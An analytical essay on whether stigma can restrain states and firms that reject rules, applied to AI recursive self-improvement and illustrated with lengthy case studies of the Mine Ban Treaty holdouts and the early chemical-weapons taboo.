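# Can stigma restrain AI development among states and firms that never agree to the rules?

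## What stigma is and how it can reach those who never agreed

Stigma is disgrace that others attach to a practice and to whoever engages in it. Campaigners and governments have tried to stigmatize landmines, poison gas, nuclear weapons and the gene editing of babies, often because the states or scientists who mattered most would not accept a ban. In 2026 campaigners began trying to stigmatize the practice of letting artificial intelligence (AI) systems build their own successors with little human control.

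Supporters of AI limits turned to stigma partly because law is missing where it would matter most. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), more than twenty leaders, none from the United States or China, called in September 2026 for AI to remain under human control. Civil society groups went further that week in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), urging governments to limit self-improving AI until developers can build it safely. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a compact in November 2027 on human control of AI.

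Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026) and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Their presidents also agree that humans should stay involved in major military decisions (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The channel and the dialogue are promises to talk, and the military principle concerns the use of force, so none of these agreements limits AI self-improvement. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

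Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Roughly, a model writes code, proposes experiments and runs them, its developer uses the results to train a better model, and the better model takes over the research and does it faster. People can take part at many points in this loop, such as choosing the experiments, reading the results or deciding when training starts, and the worry grows as their involvement shrinks. In the extreme case, AI builds new and better models without any human involvement. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". Much AI-assisted research falls somewhere short of that, so the practice has no clear boundary. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has proposed setting one by requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model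 to develop the next.

Amodei made that proposal on 30 November, the same day that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits of their own (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Amodei's company and these two are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models of their time. Amodei holds that only a law can make every company comply. Eleven weeks after his first essay on the subject there was no new law, and Martin thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

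### Law, norm, taboo and stigma

A holdout is a state or firm that has not accepted a rule, whether by refusing to join, objecting or leaving. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A treaty normally applies to a company only when a state with authority over that company has joined the treaty and passed a law to implement it.

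Customary international law can bind states that signed nothing. It forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. But a state that objects openly and consistently while the custom is forming, known as a persistent objector, is not bound by it. In 1951, the International Court of Justice found that a ten-mile limit on lines drawn across the mouths of bays could not in any case apply to Norway, which had always opposed applying it to the Norwegian coast. Even a persistent objector cannot opt out of a few peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide and slavery.

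Powerful holdouts can also keep a custom from forming. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the same court looked for state practice that was extensive and virtually uniform, and that included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. For a rule on self-improving AI, the most obvious such states would be the United States and China.

A norm is a shared expectation about what a certain kind of actor should or should not do, and it doesn't need this kind of consent. A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable rather than as one option among others. Stigma is the disgrace that falls on whoever breaks a norm, and it doesn't track the law very closely. For example, a government that loses a trade dispute has broken a legal rule but suffers almost no disgrace. A norm can also cover only part of a practice. As Sauer and Reveraert (2018) point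 out in *The potential stigmatizing effect*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald found a growing taboo on using nuclear weapons but none on owning them.

A firm can take on a commitment that its own government has refused. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and seven other companies signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) alongside six governments, which did not include the United States or China. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control. The promise covers only testing, so a company can keep it while automating its research as fast as it likes.

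### What it takes to disgrace a state

The modern concept of stigma comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in *Stigma* (1963) defined it as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". On his account, no attribute is discrediting in itself. Stigma arises from a gap between the attributes a person has and those that society expects, and a society treats only a few of the countless differences between people this way. Sauer and Reveraert stress Goffman's condition that stigmatised people must hold the same beliefs about identity as the "normals", his word for people without the stigma. Someone who does not share those beliefs can still lose friends or work over the label, but has no reason to feel ashamed of it.

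Sauer and Reveraert take a further condition, that stigma depends on power, from the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan. Link and Phelan broke stigmatisation into labelling, stereotyping, separating "us" from "them", and loss of status with discrimination, and argued that all of these depend on power. Their examples are of dominant groups stigmatising weaker ones, such as the Irish in the nineteenth-century United States. This fits AI badly, because the would-be accusers are mostly middle-sized states and non-profit groups, and the accused include the two strongest states in the world.

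Nishitani (2011), in *Transnational Strategies for Norm Creation through Reputational Dynamics*, argues that material strength becomes political influence only when others find it credible, and that other members of a community can grant or withhold this credibility. A government that wants to lead on an issue needs their approval, and weaker actors can withhold that approval until it behaves better. She expects the effect to be strongest while rules are still being written, as they are now for AI. But a great power that does not want to lead on the issue has little reason to seek their approval.

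Accusers also have to choose whether to stigmatise a weapon or practice, or those responsible for it. Most writers on the subject speak of stigmatising nuclear weapons rather than their owners, and supporters of those weapons prefer this. Sauer and Reveraert reply that the stigma has to fall on the owners because its purpose is to change their behaviour. Some opponents of self-improving AI have condemned the developer as well as the practice, as in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

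In *Stigma Management in International Relations* (2014), the political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen distinguished three ways that states respond to stigma. A state may accept the label and try to regain acceptance, as Germany did after the Second World War when it acknowledged its guilt and rebuilt its identity around not repeating its crimes. A state may instead accept the norm but deny that it deserves the label. In 2000, fourteen European Union governments cut back political contacts with Austria because a far-right party had joined its government. Austrian leaders did not defend extremism, but insisted that Austria was a normal European democracy and that the other governments were treating it unfairly.

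Adler-Nissen's remaining response is counter-stigmatisation, in which the accused takes pride in the label or turns it against the accusers. Her example is Cuba, which treated its isolation by the United States as a mark of independence and presented Washington as the real offender. This is the worst outcome for anyone hoping to restrain a holdout, because more condemnation can then make the practice more attractive at home.

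The American reaction to proposals for AI limits hints at how opponents might resist an attempt to stigmatize AI research. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but small rivals cannot. Sacks was replying to a proposal for regulation, and nobody had yet made AI research disgraceful in Washington, but opponents could use the same argument against anyone who tried.

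### How disgrace can reach a holdout

The most direct route runs through a state's standing among other states. Nishitani treats stigmatisation as a harsh form of shaming, aimed less at the offender than at an audience of other governments, international organisations and the public. Many in that audience have no strong view and will follow the crowd. On her account a government of this sort joins a norm when

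*cost to reputation of staying out > cost of changing policy.*

The left-hand side rises with the number of states that have already joined, because those that stay out become more isolated. Each new supporter therefore makes the next more likely, and support can spread suddenly, which Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink named a norm cascade. This can happen without anyone changing their moral views. The process stalls where the right-hand side of the inequality is larger. A government that expects self-improving AI to settle its economic and military rank would give up a great deal by joining, and it is hard to see how much isolation would outweigh that.

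Domestic politics can raise the left-hand side. Supporters of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons hoped it would start a debate inside the democracies that own such weapons or rely on an ally's. They did not expect it to disarm anyone by itself, as Sauer and Reveraert explain. Condemnation from abroad gives local opponents something to cite, which helps them make the practice harder to defend, and a government may eventually find it easier to drop the practice than to justify it. This depends on opponents being free to speak and on leaders having to answer them, so it should work better in Washington than in Beijing.

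Allies can decline to help. A country that has joined a weapons ban may forbid its soldiers to assist a partner who uses the weapon. This is a familiar difficulty for states outside the Mine Ban Treaty (the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines) whose allies belong to it. The holdout then has a practical reason not to deploy the weapon, whatever it thinks of the ban. This effect comes partly from law, since the ally is obeying its own treaty obligations, but it reaches a state that those obligations do not bind.

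Stigma can put financial pressure on companies. When a bank refuses to lend to the makers of a stigmatised product, or a pension fund sells their shares, capital becomes more expensive or harder for them to raise. They also lose customers who fear the association. The effect depends on how much of the business is at stake. A large manufacturer can give up a small weapons division with little harm, but a frontier AI company depends on having one of the best models available. If automated research is the way to build the next one, giving it up would put the company's main business at risk.

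A firm's employees may have more influence over it than its investors do. Training a frontier model takes scarce skills, and people with those skills can refuse an assignment, resign or talk to the press. Professional bodies can add to this pressure by denying membership, publication or a licence to practise. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. Amodei has confirmed that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks. This looks like the effect of pressure from staff, but the employees expressed fear of danger, which is a different motive from shame at taking part. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, since either could lead the same engineer to resign.

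The last route is the actor's own self-image. If officials come to feel that their country is not the sort that does such a thing, nobody outside has to watch or punish them. Nishitani distinguishes this deeper change from the calculated kind, in which an actor complies because disapproval hurts it and would stop complying if disapproval did little harm. Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, was counting on self-image when she wrote that stigma can make a weapon "incompatible with the identity a state wishes to hold in the world".

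Prestige works against stigma. Governments with nuclear arms tend to see them as proof of rank. They follow what Goffman called a "separate system of honor," and take pride in weapons that others consider shameful. Leadership in AI brings similar prestige. Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top national priority, and a government with that goal will not easily feel ashamed of being ahead.

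### The problem of proof

A holdout may refrain from a stigmatized practice because of the stigma, but it may also have other reasons. The practice may be of little use to it. An army loses nothing by forgoing a weapon its generals never wanted, and a developer that cannot control a model has commercial reasons not to release it. The holdout may fear retaliation, since an enemy attacked with gas can respond with gas. Or it may have a substitute that does the same job without the stigma, in which case the stigma has changed which tool is used but has not reduced the harm to victims.

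A subtler difficulty is the selection effect. A rule can seem to restrain those who accepted it when they were already inclined to refrain. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance with treaties is weak evidence that treaties change behaviour, because states mostly sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. Jana von Stein demonstrated this in 2005 with governments that had committed, under the International Monetary Fund's rules, to keep current payments free of restrictions. Earlier research had found that these governments went on to honour the commitment. Once she accounted for the conditions that had led them to make it, most of its apparent effect disappeared.

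Studying holdouts removes part of this problem, because they did not choose to join the rule. If the states that most wanted to keep a weapon stayed out, restraint among them is better evidence of stigma than restraint among members. But many states stay outside a treaty for reasons unrelated to the practice it bans, such as a quarrel with a neighbour, a dislike of inspections or the expense of joining. Such a state may never have wanted the weapon, so its restraint doesn't show that stigma had an effect.

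Taboos are harder still to document. Where one holds completely, officials never discuss the forbidden option, so the archives contain no meeting at which they turned it down. The archives would look the same if the option had been useless. The best evidence therefore tends to come from taboos and stigmas that are under strain, where someone wanted to go ahead and had to argue for it, conceal it or give it up. Four questions help to sort such cases:

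1. Did the holdout forgo something valuable? This is the most telling of the four. A good case has a military commander or a chief scientist on record as wanting the practice, no equal substitute, no credible threat of retaliation, and a decision against it all the same. A comparison over time helps too: if the usefulness of the practice stayed constant while its reputation fell, and the holdout stopped only afterwards, low usefulness is a poor explanation.

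2. Did it hide or deny the practice? A government that sees nothing shameful in what it does has less reason to lie about it. Secrecy has other causes, however. Armies conceal what would help the enemy and companies conceal what would help a competitor, so an AI developer's silence about how far it has automated its research is weak evidence of shame. A false denial after exposure, when there is no longer any secret to protect, counts for more.

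3. Did it justify itself in the norm's terms? In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state which defends an apparent breach by pleading an exception confirms the rule. The same holds for norms outside the law. "We used it only against soldiers" concedes that using it against civilians would be wrong, whereas "it is a weapon like any other" concedes nothing. Excuses are cheap, and a state can offer them for decades without changing what it does, so a holdout that passes only this test has shown that the norm governs its speech.

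4. Did it pay a price for violation? Lost allies, cancelled contracts, resignations and a fallen minister all qualify, provided that they followed from the disgrace and not from a defeat or an accident that would have brought them anyway. It also matters whether others could see the price. A violator who pays heavily may deter the next one, while a violation that everyone condemns and nobody punishes teaches other holdouts that the stigma is affordable.

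## Landmines: states outside the Mine Ban Treaty

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when a person steps on it or touches it, whether that person is a soldier or a child. Many types stay live for decades after a war ends. In 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Governments already negotiated limits on such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In 1996 those members tightened the rules on how armies could use mines but did not agree to a ban.

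In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a complete ban, whether or not the great powers came. Canada, Norway, Austria, South Africa and other middle-sized states worked on the text with campaigners, and at the final negotiations in Oslo they rejected the exemptions the United States wanted. In December 1997, 122 governments signed, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. The treaty's sponsors had bet that a strict ban without these countries would stigmatize landmines more than a weak rule that everyone could accept.

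### What the large holdouts did

Since 1999 the campaign has published an annual report, *Landmine Monitor*, which covers states outside the treaty as well as its members. The stockpile figures below are the report's estimates, and most are rough.

| State | Estimated stockpile | Known use since 1999 | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 26.5 million | Chechnya; Ukraine since 2022 | Partial moratorium since 1994 |
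| Pakistan | 6 million | Indian border, 2001–02 | Moratorium since 1997 |
| China | Under 5 million | None confirmed | Partial moratorium since 1996 |
| India | 4–5 million | Pakistani border, 2001–02 | Moratorium since 1996 |
| United States | 3 million | One incident in Afghanistan, 2002 | Moratorium since 1992; exception for Ukraine, 2024 |
| Myanmar | Unknown | Every year | None known |

Exports changed most. The United States alone exported about 5.6 million anti-personnel mines between 1969 and 1992, and China, Italy and the Soviet Union were also large suppliers. By the late 1990s the open trade between governments had almost stopped, even among states that rejected the treaty. The number of countries producing mines also fell, from more than 50 to about a dozen. But a basic mine sold for a few dollars, so exporters lost little money by giving up the trade. All five of the large holdouts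 announced their export moratoriums before the treaty opened for signature, so the treaty itself cannot have prompted them, though the campaign may have.

China's record is weaker evidence that stigma restrains states outside the treaty than it seems. Its army laid mines along the Vietnamese border during and after the 1979 war, and has not fought a war on that scale since. China regularly votes for the United Nations resolution that urges every state to join the treaty, but the vote does not commit it to anything.

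Stigma did not stop India and Pakistan from laying mines when they mobilised for war. After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, both armies massed on the border. India laid about two million mines there and Pakistan laid its own, in one of the largest mining operations anywhere since the treaty. Both governments had said for years that they shared the treaty's humanitarian aims. Neither has repeated the operation, but this may be because neither has mobilised on that scale again.

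Russia mined Chechnya from 1999 and has used anti-personnel mines "extensively" in Ukraine since February 2022, according to the campaign's findings in Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges*. Myanmar's military has laid them every year since the monitoring began and forces civilians to walk ahead of its units to set off mines, according to Counter-IED Report's *Myanmar*. BNI's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor* counts 545 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants there in 2022, 1,003 in 2023 and 2,029 in 2024. Myanmar's ruling generals were already outcasts for other reasons and make their own mines, so the stigma of using them threatened neither their standing nor their supply.

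### The United States

The best evidence that stigma restrains states outside the treaty comes from the United States, which had anti-personnel mines, fought several wars and never joined. In the 1991 Gulf War its forces used about 118,000 mines, of which nearly 28,000 were anti-personnel. It is known to have used anti-personnel mines only once since then. Special operations troops laid them in Afghanistan in 2002 while waiting for a helicopter, according to Pentagon records described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026).

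American policy changed far more than American conduct did. In 1992 Congress passed a one-year ban on exports, sponsored by Senator Patrick Leahy, which it later renewed several times. In 1994 President Bill Clinton called at the United Nations for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines. In 1996 he gave up "persistent" mines, which stay live indefinitely, except in Korea and for training. He then refused to sign the treaty, partly because the Pentagon wanted mines to slow a North Korean invasion and partly because some American anti-tank systems came packaged with anti-personnel mines. In 1998 he promised to join by 2006 if the military found alternatives.

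George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004. His policy allowed the use of self-destructing or self-deactivating mines anywhere in the world, but it ended the use of all persistent mines, including anti-vehicle mines, after 2010.

Barack Obama moved back towards the treaty. In June 2014 his administration stopped making or acquiring anti-personnel mines and announced that it was "diligently" looking for a way to join, as Just Security reported. In September it ruled out using the mines outside the Korean Peninsula, and it also ruled out helping others to do so, according to *Hagel Supports Changes to U.S. Policy on Landmines* (2014). The minefields in Korea belong to South Korea, however, and the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argues that they do not prevent the United States from joining.

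Donald Trump cancelled Obama's policy in January 2020. The Department of Defense said the old restrictions had left the military with "a critical capability gap". Commanders could now use self-destructing mines wherever they thought them necessary, according to the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*. The Pentagon at first kept this policy under Joe Biden, and in 2021 one of its officials argued that withholding mines "irresponsibly risks American lives". Later that day the department's chief spokesman announced that the policy was under review, Janes reported. In 2022 Biden restored the Obama limits. His administration cited the mines' "disproportionate impact on civilians" and contrasted American restraint with Russia's conduct in Ukraine, according to Common Dreams.

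Two years later Biden sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty and had no right to accept them. His defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said Ukraine needed something to slow Russian infantry, who were now advancing on foot ahead of their vehicles. Washington called the shipments a "limited exception" to its policy against transfers (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Campaigners condemned the decision, but it is hard to find any penalty that the United States suffered for it. The government had given a moral reason for its restraint in 2022, but it abandoned part of that restraint once an ally had a use for the weapon.

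The current policy dates from 2 December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled Biden's rules and issued an interim policy for the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. It has no geographic limits. The military's regional commanders can approve the use of self-destructing mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and need only notify the secretary afterwards. Every activated mine must be built to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. Hegseth ordered officials to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, and the interim rules apply until he signs one.

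In March 2026, images from a village near the Iranian city of Shiraz appeared to show American anti-tank mines, which would be the first the United States had scattered in a conflict since 1991. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, but Gator, the aircraft-dropped system that carries this type, often releases anti-personnel mines with them. The images show no sign of anti-personnel mines, and the US military command for the region declined to comment. Human Rights Watch asked whether anti-personnel mines had also fallen, and what American policy now was, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026).

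### The case that the treaty changed outsiders

The political scientist Richard Price was among the first to argue that the ban could influence states that rejected it. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), he described how campaigners tied the new norm to the old rule that soldiers must distinguish between fighters and civilians. They also reversed the burden of proof, so that governments had to explain in public why they still wanted a weapon that armies had treated as ordinary equipment needing no justification. In later work, Price treated the holdouts' moratoriums, excuses and promises to give up mines eventually as signs of an emerging custom, though not yet one that bound all states.

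In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), Adam Bower argues that a treaty with wide membership changes the standards by which governments judge one another, and that a state outside the treaty has to deal with those standards because most of the states around it are members. Such a state may end up explaining, limiting or hiding what it does, even though the treaty does not legally bind it.

Much of the American record fits this. Three presidents, from both parties, accepted that anti-personnel mines were a humanitarian problem, and even Hegseth justified his policy by its low risk to non-combatants. Allies added practical pressure, since British, Canadian and Australian troops fought beside Americans under laws that restricted their help with mines. The timing also supports Bower. From 2004 to 2014, US policy allowed self-destructing mines anywhere, and American forces were fighting in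 Iraq and Afghanistan for most of that decade. They are not known to have laid any, so something other than official policy was restraining them.

Mines may simply have been of little use to the American army in those wars. A mine protects a force that is staying put, but the army mostly wanted to move, and its enemies hid among civilians. In a 2002 review of the 1991 war, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the military had no evidence that American mines had killed any Iraqis or affected their movements. It also found that some commanders had been reluctant to use mines because they feared mines would endanger their own troops and limit their freedom to manoeuvre.

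Campaigners themselves had argued that armies could give up landmines with little military loss. In 1996 fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible as well as humane. The argument helped to win over governments, but it weakens the evidence for stigma, because if the officers were right, the United States gave up very little.

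### Does joining a ban change anything?

Price and Bower studied what officials said and did. *International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, uses statistics to test a related claim, that governments and rebels lay fewer mines because they have accepted a ban. Armed groups cannot join the Mine Ban Treaty, so an organisation called Geneva Call, founded in 1998, asks them to sign a separate pledge. They promise not to use, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines, and agree to let Geneva Call check. By the end of 2014, 50 groups had signed.

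The researchers paired each government with each armed group it had fought, in countries where Geneva Call was working, including Myanmar, India, Sudan, Turkey and Colombia. For each year from 2000 to 2009, they recorded which sides had signed and which had used mines. This produced 666 observations, but because of missing data, the main test of governments used only 310 and the test of armed groups used 266.

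They began with a model of reputation. A government gains standing, *r*, if it joins the treaty before the rebels sign their pledge, and loses twice as much if the rebels sign and it stays out. Giving up mines has a military cost, *w*. A government that intends to keep its word will therefore follow the rebels' example when

*2r > w.*

This is stigma working on a holdout government, though unusually it is rebels who do the shaming. Sudan looks like an example. In October 2001 its main rebel movement signed a pledge not to use mines, and the government joined the treaty two years later. But the data contain only three cases in which a government followed rebels in this way, and the Sudanese rebels had stopped using mines before they signed.

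The treaty had no statistically significant effect on governments' use of mines when the researchers jointly estimated the government's decision to join, the rebels' decision to sign and the use of mines. This method allowed for hidden factors that might affect all three, such as an army's long-standing dislike of mines. Governments that had joined did use mines less, but those that did not use mines had been more likely to join in the first place, which is the selection effect.

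Gleditsch and his co-authors write that the treaty's effect "disappears", but their figures show only that the estimate became too uncertain to distinguish a moderate effect from none. The estimated effect shrank only slightly, from −0.65 to −0.55 (a negative number means less mine use), while its standard error nearly doubled, from 0.23 to 0.44.

For armed groups, the correction had the opposite effect. Before the correction, groups that had signed Geneva Call's pledge used mines about as often as groups that had not. Afterward, the pledge was associated with much less mine use, and the result was statistically significant. This is probably because Geneva Call mostly approaches groups that have already laid mines, so its signatories started with a worse record than non-signatories. The researchers suggest that rebels may value the pledge as a rare chance of formal recognition, or may be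 especially vulnerable to monitoring. If the first explanation is right, a promise restrains an actor most when that actor badly wants to be accepted as respectable. A great power's government already has recognition, so it does not need to earn it this way.

None of this refutes Price or Bower. The study does not cover the United States, Russia, China or Pakistan, and its measure of mine use includes bombs set off by remote control, which the treaty permits. It also compares signatories with non-signatories, so it would show no effect of signing if stigma restrained both equally. One finding favours the two scholars, since governments used mines less as more countries ratified the treaty, whether or not they had joined it themselves. However, the number of ratifications rose throughout the period, so other changes over those years could explain the finding.

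### The return of the mine in Europe

The treaty lost members for the first time in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left that December, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia, and all gave its invasion of Ukraine as the reason. Abramson calls these the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

Finland's case is the most revealing because it long refused to join the treaty and then did. It stayed out until 2012 because its army wanted mines to defend a border of some 1,300 kilometres with Russia. By then it was one of the last European Union members outside the treaty. After joining, it destroyed about a million mines. This is among the better examples of a government giving up a weapon its generals valued in order to meet the standards of its peers.

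In October 2026 the Finnish military announced that it wanted to buy a million new landmines. According to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), it plans to spend about 100 million euros and hopes that Finnish factories will start production in 2028. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, counted about half a dozen companies able to make them, and several had shown that they were willing. In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress*, Overton (2026) objected that the plan endangers civilians and weakens the treaty's protections, but such objections have not stopped it.

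The five governments faced little punishment for leaving. At the members' meeting in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security worries, and the final report expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. The departing states had followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure and waited out the six months' notice, so they did not break the law. But their withdrawal showed that a respectable democracy could take up landmines again without losing its good standing.

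Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for this, and the other members rejected the move at the December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend. UN News (2025) reported signs that Ukrainian forces had used mines in 2024 and 2025, some of them apparently dropped by drones. Kyiv was still investigating reports that its troops had laid mines around the city of Izium in 2022, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). The investigation and the legal argument for suspension suggest that the government cared about the ban, but the ban did not stop its forces from using mines.

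The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2026*, published on 24 November 2026, found new use of anti-personnel mines by the governments of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Of these, only Ukraine belongs to the treaty. Armed groups used mines in at least twelve more countries, including Colombia and Togo. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest figure since 2020. At least 1,955 of them died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Civilians made up 84 per cent of the victims. Myanmar had the most casualties for the third year running, with 1,891, followed by Syria with 1,602.

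These totals are a poor measure of how well the norm is holding, because they include people hurt by unexploded bombs and shells and by old mines as well as new ones. Syria's figure rose by more than half because refugees came home to contaminated land after the Assad government fell, not because anyone had started laying mines again. The number of governments using mines is a better measure. It was at least a dozen around 1999. By 2009 the campaign could confirm only two, Russia and Myanmar, and it now counts five.

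### Did stigma hold only where mines mattered little?

The pattern among the holdouts suggests that their restraint depended mostly on how much they needed mines. The United States went without them in wars where they would have helped little, and China had no war in which to use them. India, Pakistan and Russia laid mines when they feared or fought a neighbour's army, and Myanmar's generals, who were fighting for survival at home, never stopped laying them. Treaty members behaved in much the same way. After Russia invaded Ukraine, some of the members that felt most exposed decided that mines were worth the stigma.

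Campaigners dispute that mines have much military value anywhere. At the December 2025 meeting, some governments that side with them argued that any military value is small compared with the human harm. This may be a good reason to ban mines, but it weakens part of the case that stigma restrains armies, since they need little persuading to give up a weapon that isn't very useful.

Their better reply is that a weapon's usefulness can change. In the early 1990s dozens of armies bought mines, trained with them and considered them essential. After the ban, many stopped buying and training, and put their money into other ways of holding ground. Mines are less useful to an army that has forgotten how to fight with them, so their low military value may partly be a result of the stigma. The American case offers some support for this. In his memorandum, Hegseth calls mines a "force multiplier" and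 orders commanders to look for gaps that earlier policies may have left, which suggests that the United States had given up some military capability by restricting mines.

Campaigners also point to the treaty's reach. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, and even after five departures the treaty has 162 members, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Lebanon stands out because it has a hostile border, and Israel fought the armed group Hezbollah on its territory as recently as 2024. The campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, said of the withdrawals in 2025 that "turning back is not an option". Finland and its neighbours have since left, but no other member has yet followed them.

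The most durable American restraint concerns persistent mines. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden disagreed about much of the rest of landmine policy, but no administration since 2010 has tried to restore persistent mines to general use, and Hegseth's interim rules still forbid them in combat. These mines maim farmers and children years after a war, and they attracted most of the campaign's anger. The United States also had self-destructing mines as a substitute, so it could give up the most stigmatized type of mine without losing the weapon's military function. Campaigners have never accepted this distinction, because self-destruct mechanisms fail and a mine that stays active for 30 days can still kill a civilian during that time.

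## Chemical weapons: from the world wars to Syria

Poison gas is a harder test of stigma than landmines, because senior commanders in the Second World War asked to use it and were refused. By 1917 the armies on the Western Front were using gas routinely. In June 1925 governments agreed to the Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods" in war but leaves states free to make and store such weapons.

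In practice, the ban also covered only the first use of gas by one member against another. Members promised to be bound only "as between themselves", as Zanders explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025). A member could still use gas against a state that had not joined, against a colony or a rebel group, or against any member that used it first. Many governments wrote this right to retaliate into their ratifications.

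The United States and Japan both signed the Protocol in 1925, but Japan did not ratify it until 1970 and the United States waited until 1975, even though the Protocol grew out of an American proposal. Both therefore fought the Second World War as holdouts, and both had stocks of gas. A Senate committee approved the Protocol in 1926, but the full Senate did not vote on it at the time, according to *Geneva Protocol*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. Much of the opposition came from the army's Chemical Warfare Service. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* recounts that the service's chief, General Amos Fries, thought disarmament was a communist plot and found allies in Congress, the American Chemical Society and veterans' groups.

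### How gas became shameful

Richard Price argued that nothing about gas itself made the stigma against it inevitable. *Norms and Deterrence*, by Price and Tannenwald, traces the stigma to a series of chance events that began at the 1899 peace conference in The Hague. Delegates there banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet built such a shell, and the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it hardly mattered. When Germany released chlorine from cylinders in the First World War, it argued that gas was no crueller than tearing soldiers apart with artillery.

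After the First World War, chemical manufacturers wanted protective tariffs and gas officers wanted to keep their departments, so both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Opponents of gas made the same frightening predictions, and nobody contradicted them. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts advised treating gas like high explosive and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pressed for a complete ban instead. The other delegates agreed, partly because they thought they were repeating old promises and partly because the ban would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. France never ratified the treaty because it disliked the clauses on submarines, but negotiators in Geneva later reused the wording on gas.

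Zanders gives further evidence that the norm was still unsettled. In 1920 the League of Nations' military advisers said gas was cruel, but no more so than some other weapons if armies used it only against soldiers. The League's Council condemned gas anyway, partly because the press knew the Council was discussing it. In 1925 the lawyers at Geneva could not agree on whether international law already prohibited gas. The Protocol nonetheless opens by declaring that "the general opinion of the civilized world" had "justly condemned" its use. Later governments could cite this wording as proof of a consensus that the drafters had partly assumed.

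Gas injured roughly a million men in the trenches, but artillery and machine guns killed far more. The suffering alone therefore doesn't explain why governments singled out gas, and accident, which Price emphasizes, may also have played a part.

### The United States: a holdout that refrained

By the time of Pearl Harbor, every American president since Warren Harding had called gas immoral and promised to respect the Protocol, according to American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985). In his *Letter to the Senate on Chemicals in Warfare*, Franklin Roosevelt objected to renaming the Chemical Warfare Service the "Chemical Corps" because the new name would dignify it, and he hoped to abolish the service one day.

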